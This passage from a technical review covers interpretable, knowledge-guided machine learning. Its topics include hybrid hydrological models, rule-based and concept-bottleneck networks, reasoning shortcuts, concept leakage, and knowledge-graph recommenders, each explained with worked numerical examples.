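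Low entropy can also mislead. Nonsense, which has its three stores in the wrong order, had the lowest median entropy of the hybrids, apparently because the LSTM could easily make it behave like a different model. To see how, the researchers plotted the stores and parameters for one catchment, 73014. The groundwater store stayed almost level, so it had little effect on the changes in flow. The capacity of the soil store rose and fell with the amount of water in it, so the store was always about full and any new water ran straight through. Together, the three stores behaved like a single store with a delay.

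The SHM hybrid for the same catchment also left its groundwater store unused and sent most of the water through the fast store. Its predicted flows were much like those of the ordinary SHM, so nobody could have detected the change by looking at the predictions. Anyone explaining the river's flow from the SHM diagram would have described processes the model was not using.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tried a looser kind of hybrid, in which the LSTM receives the output of a finished physical model as an extra input. The Nonsense model's output lowered the LSTM's entropy in close to 80% of catchments, more often than the realistic model's output did. Evidently, an input can be useful to a network without being physically meaningful. *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026), which summarises this work, calls it "risky at best" to claim that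 a model is interpretable because its developers prescribed a constraint.

### What the named stores are still good for

Hybrids can estimate quantities they were not trained to predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in their SHM hybrid with soil moisture in ERA5-Land, a global dataset partly produced by a model. The median correlation was 0.86, although the hybrid was trained without soil moisture data. Its soil store also behaved almost exactly as it did in SHM without an LSTM, with a correlation of 0.96. In most catchments, then, the LSTM improved the flow predictions without disrupting this particular store.

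The wrong models weaken this evidence, because their soil stores reached correlations of 0.82 and 0.85. Soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, and every model received both as inputs. An earlier study by Lees and colleagues reached a higher correlation, 0.90, by training a small extra model, called a probe, to read soil moisture from the internal state of an ordinary LSTM. A probe needs some soil moisture data, so a hybrid is still useful where none exist. But a high correlation does not prove that the store labelled "soil" works the way soil does.

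The physics also helps people to recognise bad data. The SHM hybrid did worse than a constant prediction in 44 catchments, against 3 for the LSTM alone. In 37 of those 44, the ordinary SHM also had some of its worst results, which suggests that the rainfall or evaporation records were wrong. The LSTM can correct for rainfall records that are consistently too low because, unlike a hybrid, it doesn't have to conserve water. A hybrid's failure therefore gives hydrologists a reason to check the records.

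### Networks that conserve mass

Another approach is to build the network itself out of stores. In a mass-conserving perceptron, each unit holds an amount of water X and updates it each day:

X_{t+1} = X_t + G^U·U_t − G^O·X_t − G^L·X_t

U is the rain. The gates G are fractions between 0 and 1 that set how much of the rain enters, how much water leaves for the river and how much evaporates. The rest stays in the unit, so the unit cannot create or destroy water. For example, if a unit holds 100 mm, and 5% flows to the river and 2% evaporates, 93 mm remains.

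This looks much like the one-store hybrid, but the gates vary differently. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling* (Farmani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version in which the gate to the river depends only on how full the store is, through a curve that has two learned numbers and that a person can plot. The same amount of water in the store always produces the same outflow, and a drop from 100 mm to 98 mm would not normally make the flow jump from 5 mm to 14 mm.

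Farmani and colleagues started with a simple soil store and added one process at a time, such as a limit on how fast rain can soak in. They tested the results on 15 American catchments with a different score, for which 1 is again perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The median rose from about 0.62 for the simplest model to 0.77 for the fullest, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM. They report a median of 0.81 when they pick the best of the 20 versions for each catchment, but that choice seems to rely on the test scores, so 0.77 is the fairer figure.

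In one snowy catchment, the best version scored only 0.29, while the LSTM scored 0.69. The researchers think this is probably because their model has no separate store for snow and so cannot hold water back until spring. An advantage of readable parts is that anyone who knows the catchment can see what is missing, whereas it would be much harder to work out why an LSTM had failed.

Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation*, built a larger model that includes snow and groundwater, and applied it to 50 American catchments. They found that the learned gates behaved plausibly, and they compared the snow store with separate snow observations. They also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Simpler versions worked adequately in wet conditions but failed in dry ones,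 when groundwater keeps a river flowing. This is better evidence than a good overall score, because removing the groundwater store caused the specific failure that hydrologists would expect.

However, each gate in this larger model can depend on the weather and the other stores as well as its own store. Jawad and colleagues compare each gate to a small neural network. A gate that uses more information is harder to plot, and it makes the model more like the hybrids whose parameters can change freely.

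Conserving water also does not guarantee that a store keeps its meaning. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026) compared many mass-conserving models across 513 American catchments. The best matched the best LSTMs, with a median score of 0.90, and used an average of about 69 learned parameters instead of 116. Models with two stores, which are small enough for a person to study, had a median of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for one store. Going from two stores to five added only 0.01.

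Training adjusted the stores labelled "snow" and "soil" to predict river flow, and nothing required them to keep representing snow and soil. Wang and Gupta advise against reading these labels literally. They also selected the best model for each catchment twice, once from designs with fixed pathways between stores and once from more flexible networks. The two selections agreed on the number of stores in about 75% of catchments, but on the exact design in only 34%. The data can show roughly how many stores a catchment needs, but often not what those stores are.

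### Putting the expertise into the inputs

If people need to understand every step of a prediction, developers can put expert knowledge into a few inputs and combine them with a simple model. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) does this to find overshooting tops in satellite images. These domes of cloud rise above the flat top of a thunderstorm and often accompany hail or tornadoes. Forecasters recognise them because they are cold, bright and bumpy.

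The researchers turned each of these signs into a number for every pixel. For bumpiness they used a standard formula for contrast:

contrast = Σ p(i, j)(i − j)²

Here p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs in which one pixel has brightness i and the other has brightness j. A pair with equal brightness adds nothing to the result, and a pair that differs by 3 counts nine times as much as one that differs by 1. The researchers set the result to zero wherever the cloud was warmer than 250 K (−23°C), since overshooting tops are colder than that.

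An explainable boosting machine, the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, then added up scores for the three inputs and for pairs of them. People can plot the scores for each input as a curve.

One curve had an odd spike that counted very dark pixels as evidence of a storm. The researchers first guessed that these were shadows cast by overshooting tops. When they checked the images, they found that the pixels were small low clouds and other dark areas, and they flattened the spike by hand. Their wrong guess shows that people can misinterpret even a curve that describes the model exactly. The researchers also changed the curve for bumpiness so that bumpiness counted for more.

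After the edits, the model found 14.4% of the pixels labelled as storm, up from 7.0%. The share of its detections that were correct fell slightly, from 51.9% to 48.7%. These figures are hard to interpret because the labels mark all vigorous storm cloud, not just overshooting tops. A perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled pixels. The edited model also marked more than twice as many pixels as before, and lowering the detection threshold would have had a similar effect. The scores therefore do not show that the edits improved the model's reasoning.

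Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more complex models are more accurate. Their model also confuses overshooting tops with other cold features of severe storms, because its three inputs are not enough to distinguish them. As with the missing snow store, people can trace this error to something the model lacks. The scores for pairs of inputs are harder to interpret. The scores for one pair make physical sense, because they highlight cold, dark areas where an overshooting top casts a shadow. The researchers found no physical meaning in the scores for another pair and think they only correct errors in the main curves.

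### Signs that a model is bypassing its physics

The first thing to examine in a hybrid model is how its parameters change over time. Slow seasonal changes may be realistic. In British catchment 15016, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that the parameters followed the seasons and that the LSTM improved the flow predictions only modestly. In catchment 9002, most parameters changed sharply from day to day, and the LSTM raised the flow score from 0.73 to 0.90. Rapid changes combined with a large gain in accuracy suggest that the LSTM is supplying something the physical model lacks.

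Parameters may also settle at the limits of their permitted range. In the Nonsense hybrid, training pushed the delays in the first two stores down to their lower limits, because water should not have passed through those stores first. Another sign is a value far from that in the physical model alone. In catchment 73014, the capacity of the Nonsense model's soil store was 399 mm without the LSTM and averaged 84 mm with it. If a store never fills or empties, or its capacity follows its contents, the diagram no longer describes the model.

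A team can also fix most of the parameters to test how the predictions change. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary only one of SHM's eight parameters, the hybrid predicted flow only slightly better than SHM alone. Most of the usual gain must therefore have come from varying the other parameters. Fixing them makes the model easier to interpret but loses much of the accuracy that the LSTM was added to provide.

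Networks trained with a penalty have no named parameters to inspect, so the team has to check the residual instead. Training reduces it only at the chosen points, and *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) warns that it may remain large where those points are sparse. The team should therefore calculate the residual at new points, especially where people will rely on the predictions.

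## Building logic rules and labelled concepts into a model

A logic rule can divide a neural network into named parts, much as a diagram of water stores divides a hydrological model. For example, the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" has three terms, and developers can give each its own unit, or artificial neuron. People can then read each unit's output as a statement about the road. As with the stores, this works only if each unit still represents its term after training.

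### Turning rules into a network

In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), used this idea to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. They took their rules from the biological literature. Two of them are:

- contact if (minus-35 region) and (minus-10 region)
- promoter if (contact) and (conformation)

"Contact" means that a protein involved in reading genes can attach to the DNA at two sites, each named for its distance from the start of the gene. "Conformation" refers to the twist of the DNA, which must line up the two sites. Further rules list the DNA letters expected at each site.

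Every term becomes a unit, and a link with a weight of 4 joins each condition to its conclusion. (Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that 4 works well.) A condition with "not" in front of it gets a weight of −4. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(input − bias))

For an "and" rule with P positive conditions, the bias is (P − ½) × 4, so it is 6 for both rules here. If both sites are present, the contact unit receives 4 + 4 = 8, which is 2 above the bias, so its activation is 0.88. With only one site, it receives 4 and its activation is 0.12. The promoter unit works the same way, so if contact is at 0.88 and conformation is at 1, its activation is 0.82.

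For an "or" the bias is only 2, so one true condition is enough to switch the unit on. When several longer rules lead to the same conclusion, as four rules do for conformation, each rule first gets its own unit. Otherwise, half the conditions of one rule and half those of another could together switch on the conclusion.

The network now gives the same answers as the rules, and the next steps let it learn what the rules left out. Developers can add spare units between the inputs and the output, and they add inputs for any DNA letters that the rules don't mention. They also link every unit to all the units one level up, giving the new links a weight of zero. Then they add a tiny random number to every weight, because units with identical weights would all learn the same thing during training.

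Finally, Towell and Shavlik train the network on examples in the usual way, except that they use a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. A network built from rules starts out confident even where it is wrong, and the standard error measure at the time barely corrected such mistakes.

The dataset contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The rules alone recognised none of the promoters, because they required an exact match and real promoters vary. After about 15 training examples, the network built from the rules had an error rate within five percentage points of its rate after 80. An ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to get that close to its own best. Starting from rules helps less when data are plentiful. On another DNA task, with 3,190 examples, the ordinary network's error rate was about two percentage points lower after training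 on the largest set.

Towell and Shavlik also built networks with the same layout but random starting weights. These networks did worse on new sequences, so the layout alone did not account for the rules' benefit.

### Getting the rules back out

Training changes the weights, so the original rules no longer describe the network exactly. The promoter network had about 3,000 links, too many for anyone to read. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a method for turning such a network back into rules. The method groups links with similar weights and sets each link's weight to its group's average. It then removes groups that make no difference, retrains the biases, and writes each unit as a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true".

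Suppose a unit has a bias of 11 and seven incoming links, four with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little to switch the unit on. Two strong links alone add up to 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and the rule is "at least two of the three conditions with strong links".

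For the promoter network, the two rules at the start of this section had merged into one:

- promoter if (minus-35 region) and (minus-10 region)

The extracted rules no longer included conformation. Another program for revising rules also dropped it, and a third seldom used it. Towell and Shavlik concluded that DNA outside the two contact sites matters less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. This partly answers the worry that people can't learn anything new from a model built on what they already believe. Here, training on examples could change the built-in rules, and people could see the change in the extracted rules.

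Some of the other extracted rules are hard to read. One rule for the minus-10 region adds 3.8 for every letter that matches one pattern and 3.0 for every match with another, subtracts 3.0 for every match with a third, and requires a total above 10. The researchers judged comprehensibility mainly by counting rules and conditions, and didn't test whether biologists understood the rules.

The extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the training examples in the promoter task and 93% in the other DNA task. But where the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. The rules therefore usually can't explain why the network made a particular mistake, because they don't reproduce it.

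Bad rules can also make a network perform worse than it would with no rules. The researchers took an artificial puzzle with a known solution and damaged the correct rules in 15 ways. Seven of these changes left the network unable to fit even its training examples, although an ordinary network reliably solved the puzzle after seeing 47% of the possible cases.

The extraction method gives each trained unit the name it had before training. Towell and Shavlik examined their networks and found that units usually kept their original meanings, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in general. Their networks start with weights that match the rules, whereas many later methods start with random weights and use the rules only to assess the network's output. With those methods, there is less reason to expect a unit's meaning to match its name.

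### Making a rule differentiable

To use a rule as a penalty in the loss, training has to know whether a small change in the network's output would bring it closer to obeying the rule. A rule that is simply true or false can't provide this. Fuzzy logic solves the problem by allowing statements to be partly true. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these formulas, where a and b are numbers between 0 and 1:

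- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- if a then b = 1 − a + ab

Suppose a driving model gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.9 and "stop" a score of 0.6. The rule "if pedestrian, then stop" is then true to degree 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64, and training adjusts the model to increase this value. Raising the "stop" score increases it, as the developers intend, but so does lowering the "pedestrian" score, because the rule counts as fully true when that score is 0.

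*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns about this kind of trivial solution, especially where rules provide most of the training signal. A related problem arises when a rule covers many pictures. In an example from Badreddine and colleagues, a rule is true to degrees 1, 0.7 and 0.8 in three cases, for an average of 0.83. The first case inflates the average because it scores 1 only because the rule doesn't apply to it. Their system lets developers exclude such cases, which lowers the average to 0.75.

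Another weakness of fuzzy logic is that logically equivalent wordings of a rule can give different results. For example, "exactly one of A, B and C is true" can be written as "at least one is true, and no two are true together", or as the three permitted cases joined with "or". If the predicted probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the formulas above give 0.614 for the first version and 0.542 for the second.

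Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, avoid this by calculating the probability that the rule holds, treating the outputs as independent:

- only A is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only B is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only C is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582. The semantic loss is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.582 = 0.541, and any equivalent wording of the rule gives the same loss. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.196. The calculation needs no label, because the rule doesn't specify which of the three should be true.

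The number of combinations of true and false values doubles with every extra variable, so listing them soon becomes impossible. Xu and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses calculations across combinations, although this can also be slow for complicated rules.

In a test on handwritten digits, the semantic loss encoded the rule that a picture shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled pictures, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on unconfident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on stating the rule. Two fuzzy versions of the rule left training with almost nothing to improve, because one always had a value of exactly 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1.

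Rules helped more when a valid answer had a complicated structure. In another test, a network had to find the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. With the semantic loss, about four in ten outputs were therefore valid paths but not the correct answer.

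### Where the rule sits in the finished model

The semantic loss is a soft constraint that uses the rule only during training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with systems that keep the rule as a final layer. In the best known of these, DeepProbLog, a neural network predicts the concepts in the rule, and the final layer calculates each label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. A label that contradicts the rule gets a probability of exactly zero.

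Logic rules make a model easier to explain when they form its final layer than when they only constrain its output. Beckh and colleagues describe a system that uses fuzzy rules to stop an image model from labelling a tail as part of a table. Anyone can read those rules, but the network itself remains as opaque as one trained with a physics penalty. With a final layer made of rules, the network has to supply a value for "pedestrian" and a value for "red light" before the layer can produce an output. People can inspect those values and follow the logic from there.

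### Giving concepts their own labels

Developers can also name the concepts without supplying a rule. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the model predicts concepts from the input and another predicts the label from the concepts alone. People label the concepts in the training data, and the loss has one term for concept errors and another for errors in the final label. The prior knowledge is the list of concepts and people's judgements about where they occur.

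In the simplest version, the last step is a weighted sum. An imaginary driving model might learn:

stop score = 3 × pedestrian + 3 × red light − 2

The car stops if the score is above zero. If the model gives both concepts 0.1, the score is −1.4 and the car drives on. An engineer who sees a pedestrian in the picture can change the pedestrian value to 1, which raises the score to 1.3 and makes the car stop. This is one of the main attractions of the design, since nobody could fix an ordinary network's mistake by editing one number.

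The drawback is that somebody has to label every concept in a large number of pictures. A list of concepts that omits something important also limits how accurate the model can be.

Concept whitening needs less labelling because the main training pictures do not need concept labels. The concepts come from a separate set of pictures that people have labelled with words such as "aeroplane" and "table". As Beckh and colleagues explain, Chen and colleagues replaced a standard layer of an image classifier with one that removes the correlations between its outputs and then rotates them so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. Developers can then see how far a picture extends along each axis, although later layers may still combine the axes in ways that are hard to trace.

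Concept activation vectors leave the model unchanged. Kim and colleagues take a trained network and run two sets of pictures through it, one showing a concept and the other chosen at random. They fit a flat boundary between the network's internal responses to the two sets. The concept's vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, and they can measure how far any new picture's response points in that direction.

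Finding such a direction in a network is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept than building the direction in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a network may not use a piece of information even when a separate classifier can read it out of the network. For instance, a network might respond differently to striped and plain animals but ignore the difference when classifying the animal.

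### Right answers from wrong concepts

Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually train rule-based models on the final labels alone. They hope that the rule will force the network to learn the right concepts, but often it doesn't. When a model predicts the labels accurately and satisfies the rule but learns the wrong concepts, Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

A model can predict every label correctly even if it gets every concept wrong. Under the rule "label = A xor B", for example, the label is 1 if exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose a model gets both concepts backwards. When A is true and B is false, it predicts that A is false and B is true, so the label is still 1. When both are true, it predicts that both are false, so the label is still 0.

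Addition has the same weakness. Marconato and colleagues imagine a model that learns to read handwritten digits from two sums: pictures of 4 and 5 add up to 9, and pictures of 3 and 2 add up to 5. The model could read the digits correctly, but it could also read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the training data perfectly, and 59 of them are wrong.

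In one driving example, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model can mistake pedestrians for red lights without making a wrong decision in training. When it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is then that there was a red light.

That explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because the red-light value did make the car stop. Setting that value to zero would change the decision, as expected. But the concept's name is wrong, and someone has to compare the concept with the picture to find that error, because testing the model's reasoning can't reveal it. For the same reason, a formal proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true does little to protect a pedestrian whom the model classifies as a red light.

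The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues add an emergency rule that lets the car proceed if there is no pedestrian. When a pedestrian is present, the model predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two concepts play the same role in every rule, a model can swap them without penalty, so neither more data of the same kind nor a different way of enforcing the rules will solve the problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) found shortcuts hard to remove and concluded that they cast doubt on the interpretability of existing rule-based models.

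### How to rule out shortcuts

The digit example shows how the remedies work. If the developers add another sum, in which pictures of 2 and 4 make 6, only 6 of the 60 readings remain. If they also label some pictures of the digit 2, only the correct reading remains. Labelling the 2s without adding the sum would have left ten. A few labels can therefore help settle the meaning of unlabelled concepts, but only if the rules connect those concepts to the labelled one. These counts are correct only if the model reads every picture of a given digit in the same way, which a flexible network need not do.

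Training on a second task can also help. If a model has to predict "A and B" as well as "A xor B", it can no longer reverse true and false for both concepts, because it would then predict that "A and B" is true when both are false. But if it reads A and B from the same picture, it can still mistake each for the other, since swapping them doesn't change the result of either rule. In the driving example, training on the emergency rule would penalize the model for confusing pedestrians with red lights.

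Another idea is to require the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same concept, because it could not redraw both. It does not prevent the model from consistently swapping the concepts for two digits, because a swap preserves all the information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

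If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can still try to find out which concepts it affects. One way is to train several models that satisfy the rules in different ways and see where they disagree. In the digit example, a group of such models would give many different readings for a picture of 4. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tested a method of this kind on three types of rule-based model. The method made the models, which were otherwise overconfident, less certain about the concepts that shortcuts affected, and it needed no concept labels.

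A team can use the uncertainty to see where labels would be most useful, but it doesn't correct the concepts. Marconato and colleagues review many remedies and say that nobody has yet found an effective one that avoids substantial labelling costs.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models learn their concepts from labels, so the concepts should mean what people expect. But a concept's score can be accurate and still carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage.

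*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male, and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. Suppose the model gives young people in the team's shirt a score of 0.95 and other young people a score of 0.85. Both scores count as "young", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the last step of the model can use the difference to recognise the shirt. Someone reading the model's explanation would then think that youth affected the prediction, when it was actually the shirt.

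Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a user changes the score to 1 because the person is certainly young, the information about the shirt disappears, and the prediction may get worse even though the user was right.

Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so researchers need other ways to detect it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the final label, one from people's true concept labels and the other from the model's concept scores. If the scores lead to better predictions, they must contain information that the true labels don't.

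Other measures use mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task if

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

If half the people in a dataset are men, and youth is equally common among men and women, knowing whether someone is young provides 0 bits of information about their sex. A "young" score from which you could always tell the person's sex would provide 1 bit.

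*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using concepts that software had discovered. "Task leakage" in this table is the average extra information that a concept score carries about the label, and "leakage between concepts" is the extra information that one score carries about another. For both measures, zero means no leakage.

| Design | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
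| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A concept embedding model describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, to make its predictions more accurate. It leaked almost twice as much extra information as the basic design, which fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations leave more room for such information. The probabilistic version, which predicts a range of values for each concept, leaked the most. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

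The energy-based model's low leakage score is misleading. The model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the prediction. A team that chose a model by leakage score alone would pick the model whose concepts have the least effect on its predictions.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* therefore also counts bypasses, which are direct connections that let information reach the label without passing through a concept. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another information-based measure, tested it mostly on artificial data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

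The most direct remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no before the last step. In the basketball example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become "yes", which removes the difference between them. But the model can then no longer show uncertainty, and it can still leak information by mislabelling a concept in patterns that carry that information, such as calling older players young. Developers can reduce this risk by training the last step on true concept labels, so that it never learns to use such patterns.

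Removing leakage usually lowers accuracy somewhat when the list of concepts is incomplete. If the label depends on something that isn't on the list, a model without leakage can't use it. Adding the missing concept is better than letting the model encode it in another concept, but someone has to notice that it is missing.

### Concept layers in language models

Researchers are now adding concepts to language models, where labelling by hand is not feasible. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to add a layer to a trained language model. The method takes its concepts from an ontology and represents each one by the model's internal response to the concept's name, its definition or related texts. The new layer expresses the model's internal state in terms of these concepts. Developers can then weaken individual concepts, for example "politics" before the model decides on a loan application. The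 method needs no concept labels, but it assumes that the model's response to a word is a good guide to how the model represents the idea.

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, built concepts into a language model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters. They first used software to extract hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. Another program then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

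The concept layer sits just before the step that chooses the next words. It is additive, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions of the concepts and an unnamed remainder. For example, if "aspirin" had a score of 5, "medicine" might contribute 3, "pain" 1 and the remainder 1. Developers can amplify or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

To test whether the concept layer makes a model worse, the designers trained matching models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. Models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as the models got larger. Steerling-8B itself came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The matched comparison is better evidence of the layer's effect, because Steerling-8B differs from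 those other models in many ways besides its concepts.

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them and less on the remainder. If this trend continues, it would remove one of the main objections to concept bottlenecks, that a fixed list can't describe everything a capable model needs. But these measurements concern the inside of the model, so a better score doesn't establish that people understand its answers better.

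The exact sum doesn't rule out leakage either. "Medicine" did contribute exactly 3 to the score, but its value could carry other information, just as the value of "young" did. The remainder is designed to bypass the named concepts, so an explanation covers only the share of the score that those concepts supply.

Whether Steerling-8B contains prior knowledge in von Rueden and colleagues' sense is also debatable, because software derived its concepts from text and no independent source validated them. Some newer designs rely even less on prior knowledge. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), for example, lets a language model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of starting from a list. That saves the work of choosing concepts, but people have to work out what each dimension means after training.

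## Using knowledge graphs and ontologies as inputs to a prediction

Concept models need someone to label the concepts in their training examples. Many fields already have a knowledge graph or an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of a field's concepts and the relations between them, often arranged in a hierarchy like the ICD tree. A model can take either as an extra input. Some recommender systems score paths through a graph, and some medical models use information about broader categories to represent rare diagnoses. An edge can be readable without having affected the prediction, yet developers often call such models explainable because people can read the edges they use.

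### Recommending a film by its paths

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation*, used about a million ratings for their film recommender. For each user and film, it lists the paths of up to six steps that connect them. An LSTM reads each path and gives it a score s, and the system combines the scores of all K paths:

g = log Σₖ exp(sₖ/γ), prediction = 1 / (1 + e^−g)

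The setting γ controls how far the best path dominates. Suppose γ is 1 and three paths lead from a user to *Shakespeare in Love*, with these invented scores:

| Path | Score s | exp(s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user watched *Rush Hour*, which has the same actor, Tom Wilkinson | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| The user watched *Titanic*, and another viewer watched both films | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| The user watched another film of the same genre | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

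The third column adds up to 11.76, so the prediction is 11.76/12.76 = 0.92. Each path's weight is its share of that total, and the system would give Tom Wilkinson as the reason. Without that path, the total would be 4.37 and the prediction 0.81, which might still be enough to put the film at the top of the list. The prediction also depends on the number of paths, so a film with ten paths that each score only 0.2 would get a slightly higher prediction than this one, even though none of those paths is a good reason to watch it.

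The real case that Wang and colleagues present is also about *Shakespeare in Love*. They single out a path through another viewer for its high weight of 0.356. If the three weights add up to 1 and this is the largest, the other two must each be at least 0.288. The three paths would then have similar weights, so naming one as the reason would leave out most of what produced the score.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of their model without relations, which could not distinguish a song Ed Sheeran sang from one he wrote. The share of tests in which the right item appeared in the top five fell from 67.6% to 63.5% on film data, but only from 71.7% to 71.2% on music data. A music recommender can evidently do almost as well without the relations, even though "sung by" is the part of the explanation a listener would notice.

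In *Jointly Learning Explainable Rules for Recommendation with Knowledge Graph* (2019), Ma, Zhang and colleagues score general rules instead of individual paths. A rule is a sequence of relations, such as from a computer to its operating system and then to phones from the same family. The system adds the weighted rules to the score of an ordinary recommender and gives the rule that contributes most as the explanation. For phone products, the ordinary recommender alone put the customer's actual next purchase in the top five in 32.4% of tests, and adding the rules raised this to 35.7%. The explanation therefore reflects part of the actual calculation, but most of the system's accuracy comes from the ordinary recommender, which the rules don't explain.

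Another approach is to find the item and the path to it in the same search. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (2019), a program starts at the user, walks through the graph and recommends items that it reaches. The path shows how the program found an item, but not why its learned policy chose each step.

### Borrowing from an ontology

A neural network that predicts illness turns each diagnosis code into an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. If a code appears in only a few records, the network can't learn much about it. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, therefore mix each code's embedding with those of its ancestors in an ontology:

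gᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ eⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(f(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(f(eᵢ, eₖ))

The sums run over code i and all its ancestors. Each e is a basic embedding, f is a small neural network that scores how well two embeddings go together, and the division makes the attention weights α add up to 1.

Take a rare type of collapsed lung whose parent is "collapsed lung" and whose grandparent is "respiratory diseases". If f gives the code itself 0, its parent 1 and its grandparent 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With two-number embeddings of (4, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1), the mixture is:

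0.09 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 2) + 0.67 × (0, 1) = (0.60, 1.15)

The network then treats the rare code mostly as a generic respiratory disease.

Choi and colleagues examined the weights for four diagnoses in a model that predicts heart failure, and found them sensible. A rare type of collapsed lung with five siblings in the ontology drew mainly on its highest ancestor. A rare jaw disorder with 139 siblings drew more on its parent, whose embedding was trained on data from all of them. A very common code for high blood pressure relied mostly on its own embedding.

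However, these weights can't explain a prediction for a particular patient. The formula contains nothing about the patient, so after training, everyone with the same code gets the same weights. The weights show how the model represents a diagnosis. A recurrent network similar to an LSTM then makes the prediction, and its workings are as hard to interpret as before.

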